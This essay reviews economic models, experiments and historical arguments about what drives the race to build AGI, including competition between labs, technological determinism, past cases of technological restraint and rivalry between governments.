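In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*.

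In their model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development risks disaster, but using what already exists does not, so firms that stop keep earning money safely. When the risk is low compared with the extra profit, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues, which turns the dilemma into a problem of whether each firm trusts the other to stop.

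If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both always stop eventually. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop. But both may race forever, which makes disaster certain, if news of a stop travels slowly or if each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational. Faster news doesn't always help, because a firm that will soon hear of its rival's stop may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

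Real labs can slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose any speed from zero to one and change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is below one. There is no danger while the leading firm stays level with safety knowledge, which they call pacing, but a disaster becomes possible once the firm gets ahead. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

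Progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − *g*, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing together is worth the risk only if the rate of disaster is lower than that. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows to the safe speed loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth and is still hurt by the rival's progress, so it will tolerate a higher rate of disaster before it slows down.

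In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, two firms that start level will not pace permanently. If it is above 1, racing cannot continue permanently. Between the cutoffs, the firms may settle into either pattern, and they can get stuck racing even though both would earn more by pacing.

The width of that middle range is (1 − *g*)β, so it depends on how much each firm's progress hurts the other. This is the part of the danger that competition creates. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would race even if they could sign a binding agreement to pace, because both expect to make more money by racing. Abolishing the rivalry and keeping the profit motive would not make them careful. A critic of capital could use this result, since it shows how profit can be dangerous without any race. (The two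 economists think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, with something other than profit at stake.)

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes easier when safety research advances faster, because firms then give up less growth by waiting for it. Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide what they have built. A lab that keeps a new model secret for some months can build a lead before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short, so a firm might gain by letting outside evaluators monitor and report its internal progress.

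That is nearly the opposite of what *Racing to the Precipice* implies about information. The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot react, so seeing a close rival only tempts the leader to cut corners. Firms that compete month after month can punish a rival for speeding up, but only if they can see it doing so. Repeated competition is closer to the real industry, where labs release new models several times a year.

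### How much faster the contest makes the labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps some value, and one also wins a large commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

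Two forces make the labs go faster than they would choose to as a group. One is this contest, in which a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals even though the industry as a whole gains nothing. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up endangers all three labs but counts only its own share of the harm, here a third.

Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, at the level that is best for the three of them jointly. The table also shows what happens if only one of the two forces is at work. (The 37 months in it follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

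| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, compute doubles every six months, so even a research share of 0.06% eventually amounts to a lot. Research also has diminishing returns. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only four months.

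Delay reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime, and its findings protect every later model. Much of the result depends on this assumption. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months, neither racing labs nor labs following the common rule would slow down, because delay would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer.

Gan then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before somebody accepted it. The danger is measured as hazard, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, the cost of receiving the money a month later at an interest rate of 3% a year. A racing lab demands 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.25 points come from the cost of waiting, 0.5 points from the hazard externality and 7.5 points from the contest.

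### Why the share of the blame varies

By one measure, the contest causes about 90% of the race. If a lottery awarded the prize to one of the labs, so that speed no longer helped to win it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. That would close 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule.

But if each lab first had to account for all the harm its own speed causes, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33% with the contest still running. Removing the contest would then close only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

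The order in which we remove the two forces matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every reward for speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large. The race needs both forces, and either one alone produces a fairly slow takeoff, so whichever we remove first appears to be most of the cause. If either force could sustain the race alone, removing just one would seem to make no difference.

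The percentages also depend on how dangerous AI is. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a plausible range. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average. Below about 12%, labs would put more than half of their compute into capability research even if the prize were awarded by lottery. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though the questions weren't specifically about an unrestrained takeoff. So in this model, people have the most reason to blame the contest if they think AI is very dangerous. If they think the danger is small, they should expect a fast takeoff even without a contest.

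The most serious limitation is that Gan did not measure how strongly the prize motivates real labs. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Only the 69-month figure is therefore a result. If the other assumptions are right, the model shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race of that speed, but it doesn't show that labs race because of a commercial prize.

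At the required strength, a lab with a one-year lead over two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. This may be believable, since the advantage is modest for a year's lead and many executives would probably expect a larger one. But a lead may not last, because customers can switch to a better model. The results are sensitive to how much a head start matters. If it matters half as much, racing labs spend 8% of their compute on capability research and take 29 months. If it matters twice as much, they spend the maximum of 95% and take less than 15 months.

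The contest's share also differs from capital's share. The labs in the model have no shareholders, debts, data-centre contracts or income from customers, and they discount the future at only 3% a year. If they had investors who wanted a 10% return, the cost of waiting and the hazard externality would together account for 2.5 of the 8.3 points, up from 0.75, leaving fewer than 6 for the contest. Pressure from investors would then explain more of the race and rivalry less, although a critic of capital would blame capital for both.

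### Restraint by one lab, and publishing everything

Anthropic's position is that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, which makes some sense in this model. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs were held to that level.

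Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so the model is little help in predicting how real rivals would react to a small step.

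When labs spend more on safety, they also race harder, which offsets part of the benefit. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase their capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, taking all the extra compute from their customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

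Gan's most surprising result is that full open source would lead each lab, acting in its own interest, to choose the pace of the common rule without enforcement. If every lab published each discovery about capabilities immediately, all the labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each lab's research would advance all the labs equally, and any lab that sped things up would bring the whole danger closer for itself as well.

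Real open-source releases differ greatly from this. Labs usually publish months after a discovery, which gives them a head start, and they keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out. Gan mainly considers AI that escapes its developers' control, so the calculation excludes the harm criminals could do with published methods.

Gan assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the labs do. But investors have been paying for compute partly because they hope that one company will get ahead of the others, and if no company could, they would probably pay for less of it. Full publication might then slow AI even more than the model implies, because it would cut funding as well as remove the competition.

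### What people do in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave, whereas the results above describe what rational firms would do. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and the two split the prize if they were level.

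The winner, but not the loser, risked a setback that would take away all their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing all their earnings.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance, but these failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

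The rules of the game may explain part of the first failure. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player can get ahead and win the whole prize with a single unsafe round. In a nine-round race, that round carries a setback risk of about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group, so the risks are much closer than the group labels suggest, at least for a player who wants only a small lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had chosen unsafe in the previous round. This fits the worry that one reckless lab can make others reckless. But in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered beforehand, the pattern was weaker and fell just short of the usual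 standard of statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. The expected link between being behind and playing unsafe appears only in a more complicated analysis, and mainly among people who had just played safe. Among people who had just played unsafe, being behind went with fewer unsafe choices.

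Even if these patterns were strong, they would not show that competition makes people careless. Every participant competed with a rival for a prize, so the experiment has no comparison group without competition. People may have chosen unsafe development because it paid more in every round. A better test would keep the same payoffs and risks but split the prize evenly for some pairs, as in the example of the two labs. If those pairs played much more safely, competition would be the likely cause of the difference. Another improvement would be to make one player's recklessness endanger both, since in this game a setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

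*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of competitors, using AI language models in place of people in races of two to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect in the larger races, and the pattern differed between models. Some of the models could recite the rules well but lost track of who was ahead or miscalculated what a choice was worth, so their decisions are weak evidence of how a company would behave.

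## The case that technical progress makes the race unavoidable

Models of racing labs treat the technology as given and are used to study how fast rivals will develop it. Technological determinists try to explain why it is developed at all, and think that companies and governments decide little except who builds AGI first. On this view, removing the investors would change which labs were racing but not much else.

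### Inventions that arrive with their ingredients

In a recent Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues argue forcefully for this view. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor.

Those who argue that technical progress makes the race unavoidable draw much of their evidence from inventions that two people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

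Societies with no contact also came to resemble each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out in grids, money, tax officials and kings. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which separate societies will each find.

They apply the same reasoning to AI. From Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that the world did not have enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 until around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The gap is short, but somebody still had to decide that a language model was the best use of that much compute. Competitors matched GPT-4 about a year after its release, but they don't count as independent inventors because they already knew it worked.

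### What simultaneous invention proves

The argument from simultaneous invention is a century old. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions were inevitable and listed 148 that two or more people had made independently. They thought that every generation had enough clever people, so the timing of an invention depended mainly on what the surrounding culture already knew and could make. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, calling multiple discovery "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one". He argued that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by several if the others had not heard the news and given up.

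Merton's collection held 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed that chance would produce similar numbers. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples, on average two people will grab the same apple in 184 cases, three people in 61 and four people in 15. Nobody will touch 368 of the apples.

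This is only an illustration, since scientists aren't blindfolded, but it shows that a long list of simultaneous discoveries is compatible with many missed ones. More money might pay for more pickers. With 2,000 pickers instead of 1,000, the number of untouched apples falls from 368 to about 135. With only 100, it rises to about 905. Somebody may eventually pick every apple, but how long that takes depends on how many people can afford to spend their days picking.

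Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no particular inventor was necessary. If Bell had never lived, Americans would still have had telephones. Similarly, somebody would probably have built large language models if Sam Altman had remained a start-up investor. This counts against explaining the race by the founders' personalities.

Simultaneous invention is weak evidence against the view that capital drives the race, because the rival inventors usually shared the same incentives. Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial economies that would pay well for cheap aluminium. Bell's and Gray's lawyers were at the patent office because a patent grants a temporary monopoly. Whittle and von Ohain worked in countries that were rearming. To separate the effect of the technical ingredients from that of the incentives, we need cases where a society had one without the other.

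### One avenue of advance

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner offered a more careful defence of determinism. He argued that the technology of production follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so that no society could reach nuclear power without first mastering electricity. As evidence, he pointed to simultaneous invention, and argued that technology makes few sudden leaps (nobody was trying to extract power from the atom in 1700) and that scientists can often foresee its general direction decades ahead.

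Heilbroner explained the fixed order in which technologies appear by two constraints. A society can't apply knowledge that it doesn't have, and it needs industries able to make the parts. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required large iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder in the eighteenth century. In Heilbroner's account, technical progress therefore depends partly on capital, because a new technology needs many specialised industries, which grow only as a society accumulates it.

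The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recalls an episode in AI's history that fits these constraints well. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative. It failed despite military backing, fear of Japanese competition and the promise of commercial opportunities. Two of the supposed drivers of today's race were present, but the computers of the time were far too weak.

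Technical constraints therefore limit how early an invention can arrive, but they don't determine when it does. About sixteen centuries passed between Hero's steam engine and the first practical ones.

Heilbroner knew this and gave society a large role in his account. Engineers in France and England both developed interchangeable parts, but neither country widely adopted the system, for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Marx had remarked that the steam mill gives you the industrial capitalist, and Heilbroner added the reverse, that "the rising inventor-manufacturer" gave us the steam mill.

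Heilbroner concluded that determinism was a problem of one historical period, "high capitalism and low socialism". Markets had begun to determine which inventions spread, and no public body could yet guide technology, so it appeared to move by itself. Blix and Glimmer make a similar point about capital with their image of enchanted brooms. Although Heilbroner was a respected determinist in the 1960s, his position is fairly close to that of people who blame the economic system.

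### The economic premise inside the argument

The Mechanize essay has the same structure, though it draws the opposite lesson. Physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives" are the two forces that supposedly determine the future. The constraints explain what people can build and in what order, but Barnett and colleagues rely on the incentives to explain why anyone builds it.

Their main example is cleaning rooms. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms with no staff. This explains well why an employer would prefer the robots. A cooperative owned by its cleaners might want them too, since few people enjoy scrubbing floors, but its members would have less reason to hurry and would care more about the effect on their incomes.

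Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find a similar dependence in older predictions. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted a technological "singularity" based on the acceleration of technology. Ten years later, he added a claim about competition, arguing that superintelligent machines would bring such advantages that somebody would do anything to have them first.

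One version of the technical necessity argument explains the race by researchers' curiosity, without appealing to economics. Robert Oppenheimer said that physicists go ahead with a project once they see that it is "technically sweet", and many AI researchers would recognise the feeling. Curiosity sustained AGI research through the 1990s, when funding was scarce. Curious researchers can develop ideas with very little money, but they can't build a data centre unless a wealthy funder shares their curiosity.

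Barnett and colleagues therefore need to show that nobody can control the incentives themselves. Their historical examples are mostly attempts to ban or confine a technology while leaving its rewards in place, and such attempts will often fail. But a government can also change the rewards, through taxes, liability, public ownership or an agreement to share the gains. In the example of the two labs, splitting the prize ended the race without banning anything. The essay offers no evidence that changing the rewards is impossible. They argue only that nations that decline to adopt AI will fall behind, which is a reason to expect that rivals will find it hard to agree.

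There is also a tension in how the essay treats time. Barnett and colleagues concede that regulation can cause delay, and they argue for hurrying because medical advances could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today. If so, the date of AGI matters enormously, and "already written" can refer only to its eventual arrival.

### Competition as a filter on societies

Historians who study a technology closely tend to find many choices and accidents, while people who look at whole centuries tend to find a pattern that no one chose. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, argued that both can be right because they work at different scales, and he suggested a mechanism that connects them.

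Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism explains the spread of technology by selection. Some societies will refuse a new technology for reasons of religion, politics or taste. But if it brings wealth or military power, the societies that adopt it grow richer or stronger, and the others then copy them, become dependent on them or lose a war to them. Over time, nearly every surviving society comes to use the technology, even though each was free to refuse it.

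Japan, for example, chose to do without much of Europe's new technology, but it could keep refusing only until a stronger power arrived. Its rulers kept out most foreigners for more than two centuries. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports, and within a few decades the country had railways, factories and a modern navy.

This mechanism explains the Mechanize essay's evidence better than the essay does. Barnett and colleagues compare inventions to eyes, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, with similar lenses and retinas. Eyes converge because animals that see well are more likely to survive and reproduce. If inventions converge for a similar reason, how strongly they converge should depend on how hard societies compete and how quickly the losers suffer.

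Selection also spreads a technology only if its adopters do better than everyone else, and an AI that escaped its developers' control might destroy them before they gained that advantage. Selection does not work if everyone holds back, because there is no successful adopter to imitate or fear. It is strong in the AI industry, where a lab can lose customers within months, but it acts through rivalry for money and power. Dafoe's account therefore makes technical progress less a separate driver of the race than a prize that companies and governments compete for.

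### Unused wheels and cheap solar panels

Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to assist people instead of replacing them, disputes the historical evidence. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that they could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded goods on llamas' backs even though llamas can pull carts. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century.

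These examples disprove the claim that inventions follow quickly whenever their ingredients exist. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's version. A kingdom without carts could survive for centuries if its neighbours had no carts either. Today's labs and governments know what their rivals are doing and can't count on that kind of isolation, so the wheel is little help in judging whether one of them could safely hold back alone.

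The idea that each problem has only one efficient solution also looks doubtful. Drago points out that humans have two eyes and spiders have eight. Heilbroner cites a count of 21 basically different means of flying as evidence that inventions arrive in clusters, but the count also suggests that there are often several ways to do something. This matters if some kinds of AI are safer than others.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Barnett and colleagues say that societies can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well and costs about as much, which is how they explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States. Wind and solar power were once poor substitutes for coal. Governments subsidised them for decades because of the damage coal does, manufacturers learned to make turbines and panels cheaply, and wind and solar now compete on price. (Drago says they produce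 close to half of all electricity, but the worldwide share is nearer a third.) Whether a substitute exists therefore depends partly on what people chose to pay for earlier.

It is less certain that anyone can do the same for AI. Drago hopes that personal assistants and powerful specialised tools will keep human workers competitive, but the comparable change in energy took decades, and the world kept burning coal in the meantime. Doubling an accountant's productivity would not help much if a machine could do the same work for a hundredth of the price.

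Drago also points to choices in AI's history. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago concludes that such decisions brought general intelligence decades closer, citing a tenfold shortening since 2020 in experts' forecasts of its arrival. But the change in forecasts measures how much experts changed their minds, so it can't show what would have happened if Google had kept the design secret. Other researchers were working on similar networks and might have found the transformer within a few years.

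Drago also objects that the determinist position can't be refuted. If people fail to develop some technology, a determinist can always answer that its advantages were not decisive, or that we haven't waited long enough. This is a fair criticism of the essay as written. The essay answers the example of human cloning by arguing that one generation is too short a test, but it doesn't specify how many generations would be enough. Determinists could make their position testable by naming a technology in advance, explaining why it offers a quick and decisive advantage, and giving a date by which it will be developed.

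Another of Drago's objections is weaker. Mechanize recruits engineers for a future it calls inevitable, much as Calvin preached and Marx wrote a manifesto although both believed the outcome was fixed. Drago thinks this behaviour shows a lack of belief in inevitability. But a person can consistently think something is bound to happen and want it to happen sooner.

### Technologies that people held back

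In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. Biologists generally complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments.

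The pause lasted about seven months, and few people had much money to lose by it because there was no biotechnology industry yet. The scientists depended mainly on public grants, so the agencies that funded them could enforce the rules. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, and Genentech, the first big company in the field, opened in 1976. Governments later relaxed the rules as experience eased the early fears.

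The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but soon afterwards it began a huge secret programme that used the new genetic methods to develop such weapons. The academics who kept to the restraint had little to gain from breaking it, whereas the Soviet government thought it would gain a large military advantage.

Human reproductive cloning has a longer record of restraint. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Dozens of countries prohibit cloning human babies, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of one. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparently genuine counterexample, but argue that a cloned person would take decades to bring anyone a competitive advantage. That is plausible, since anyone who cloned a brilliant physicist would have to wait twenty years or more,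 and the clone might not choose physics. Infertile couples, the most obvious customers, also have other treatments.

Cloning did become a business where buyers could get something sooner. Companies sell clones of dead pets for tens of thousands of dollars, and polo players ride cloned ponies. But cloning a person also provokes moral revulsion and endangers the child, so we cannot infer from this comparison how much of the restraint on human cloning came from the lack of profit.

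Barnett and colleagues contrast these successes with some failures, such as the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years. Four of the cases compare as follows.

| | Early gain from going ahead | Alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Small, except for weapons | Older laboratory methods | Seven-month pause, then safety rules |
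| Human cloning | Small | Fertility treatment, donors | No credible reports of a birth |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Moderate | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity | Sharp decline in new building |
| Strong encryption | Large | None as good | Restrictions collapsed |

Four cases chosen partly by one side can't prove much, but the pattern supports the essay's rule that people restrain a technology when they have little to gain from it or can get the same thing elsewhere. It supports technical necessity much less, because if people built whatever their knowledge allowed, someone would have cloned a child years ago. The successful and failed attempts at restraint differ most clearly in how much somebody stood to gain, in money or in power.

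None of these technologies is a close match for AGI. Encryption software was cheap to write and spread worldwide over the internet. Training a frontier model is so expensive that, as Borretti argues, a government could plausibly stop it, but a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. The expected gains are also far larger than in any of the four cases, so by the essay's rule, restraint should be hard, for reasons that a critic of capital would fully accept.

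The essay's rule implies that restraint is easiest before AGI becomes much cheaper than human workers, the existing alternative. A machine that cost about as much as a worker and did the job about as well would be easy to do without.

### Who gains from calling AGI inevitable

Several critics have examined how companies benefit from the claim that AGI is inevitable. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that talk of AGI keeps investment flowing into chips and data centres, because a prize that always seems close justifies any amount of spending now. It also argued that such talk gives governments an excuse to leave companies alone, since if one company does not build AGI, another supposedly will. The institute adds that warnings about extinction help the industry by making its products sound powerful. The institute's doubts about what the models could do now look mistaken, but companies can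 profit from predicting AGI whether or not the prediction comes true.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares autumn 2024 essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Altman describes a sequence of ages, from stone to farming to industry, with a "path to the Intelligence Age" ahead. He sums up decades of research as "deep learning worked". In Barkett's reading, this wording presents the decisions of particular companies and investors as a natural process. Neither essay discusses revenue, competitors or what the companies owe their investors.

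The evidence is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. In the passage Barkett quotes to show Amodei's belief in destiny, Amodei says humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This is a hedged claim about a trend in political values, which AI might speed up. Barkett also studied only two essays and did not examine how readers responded to them.

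*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach concludes that the industry's belief in inevitability narrowed what the senators were willing to consider.

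The order of the hearings complicates this conclusion, because Booker spoke of the genie at the first one and Dally at the third. Booker may have heard the phrase from the industry elsewhere, or it may be a cliché that both of them knew. Blumenthal gave a more revealing reason, comparing AI to a gold rush in which everybody was trying to get to the gold and there were hardly any law enforcers. This describes strong incentives and weak law, and as a senator Blumenthal was well placed to change the law.

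Even if companies repeat the claim because it suits them, it could still be true. A bank that profits from predicting inflation may predict it correctly. Barkett says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong. Drago's company would also benefit if people believed that they could steer AI towards tools for workers. If speakers have an interest in a claim, that is a reason to give their word little weight and to look for other evidence, such as the record of inventions and restraint.

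Predictions about a race can affect the race, because the people who hear them may also be competing. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in a transformative AGI creates pressure to be first, so the belief helps produce evidence for itself. Exposing the companies' motives would not end this cycle, because each lab would still need a reason to expect the others to stop.

People can recognize how strong the incentives to build AGI are without accepting that the race is unavoidable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, calling that sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Four months earlier, he had signed an open letter asking every lab to pause the training of its most powerful systems for at least six months.

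## The case that rivalry between governments drives the race

Those who think governments drive the AI race argue that whoever builds AGI first will gain a huge military and economic advantage, and that no government can be sure its rival is holding back. On this view, each government presses ahead, and would do so even if its own companies wanted to slow down or nobody expected to make money from AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and thinks that only money and physical limits restrain either.

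### Races without private profit

The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Companies did much of the work, but not for the profit. DuPont charged only its costs plus one dollar to build the reactors that made the plutonium, because its managers didn't want to be called war profiteers.

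The United States started work on the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence officers had learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested the first bomb the following July.

The Soviet Union raced to build an atomic bomb even though it had no shareholders seeking a profit. After the Americans bombed Hiroshima, Stalin put the head of the secret police, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme that relied on prison labour and on designs that spies had stolen. The programme tested a bomb in August 1949.

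The space race had even less to do with markets, since there was no commercial reason to go to the Moon. American companies made money building the rockets, but on government orders. The race also faded once it had served its political purpose. The United States landed astronauts in 1969, cancelled three later missions, and after 1972 sent nobody back for more than fifty years. A government can stop once it has won, but a company with a popular product has to release a better one before its rivals do.

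These cases disprove the claim that only capitalism can produce a reckless technological race. They are weaker evidence about what drives the AI race, because in all of them governments chose the goal, paid for the work and owned the result. With AI, companies mostly do these things. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Governments can still speed up AI without paying for it, for example by approving data centres quickly or declining to regulate.

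### RAND's model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation that advises policymakers, models the rivalry as a game between two countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone is more likely to win. Being first is worth *A* and being second *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

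Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and that a country at the normal pace has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. If both keep to the normal pace, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 84 minus the cost of accelerating. If that cost is below 24, a country gains by accelerating, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma like that of the two labs earlier. If it is above 24, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it, so the problem becomes trust. In general, the cutoff is (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *x* is the slower country's chance of winning, *A* is the value of being first, and *B* is the value of being second.

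In this model, each country accelerates if it expects the other to, however high the cost. Its expected payoff is then 60 minus the cost if it accelerates, compared with 36 minus the cost if it keeps to the normal pace. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. A government that can't check what its rival is doing may assume the rival is accelerating, in which case its best choice is to accelerate too.

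This result depends on a questionable assumption. In the model, the harm from rushing is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and both countries suffer it even if the careful one gets to AGI first. If they suffered it only when an accelerating country won, keeping the normal pace against an accelerating rival would give a payoff of 36 minus 80% of the harm, and would be the better choice once the harm exceeded 120. So a government might hold back alone if it thought that rushed AGI would do more harm than winning was worth. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

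They also consider a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from lesser advances in the meantime. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, each country sticks to one pace throughout, and accelerating alone earns an extra 2 a year until AGI arrives. Those extra earnings last nine years on average and are worth 18 in total. The cost must now exceed 42, not 24, before the two countries can hold back together. So commercial gains along the way can keep a race between governments going even when the prize for winning would no longer be enough.

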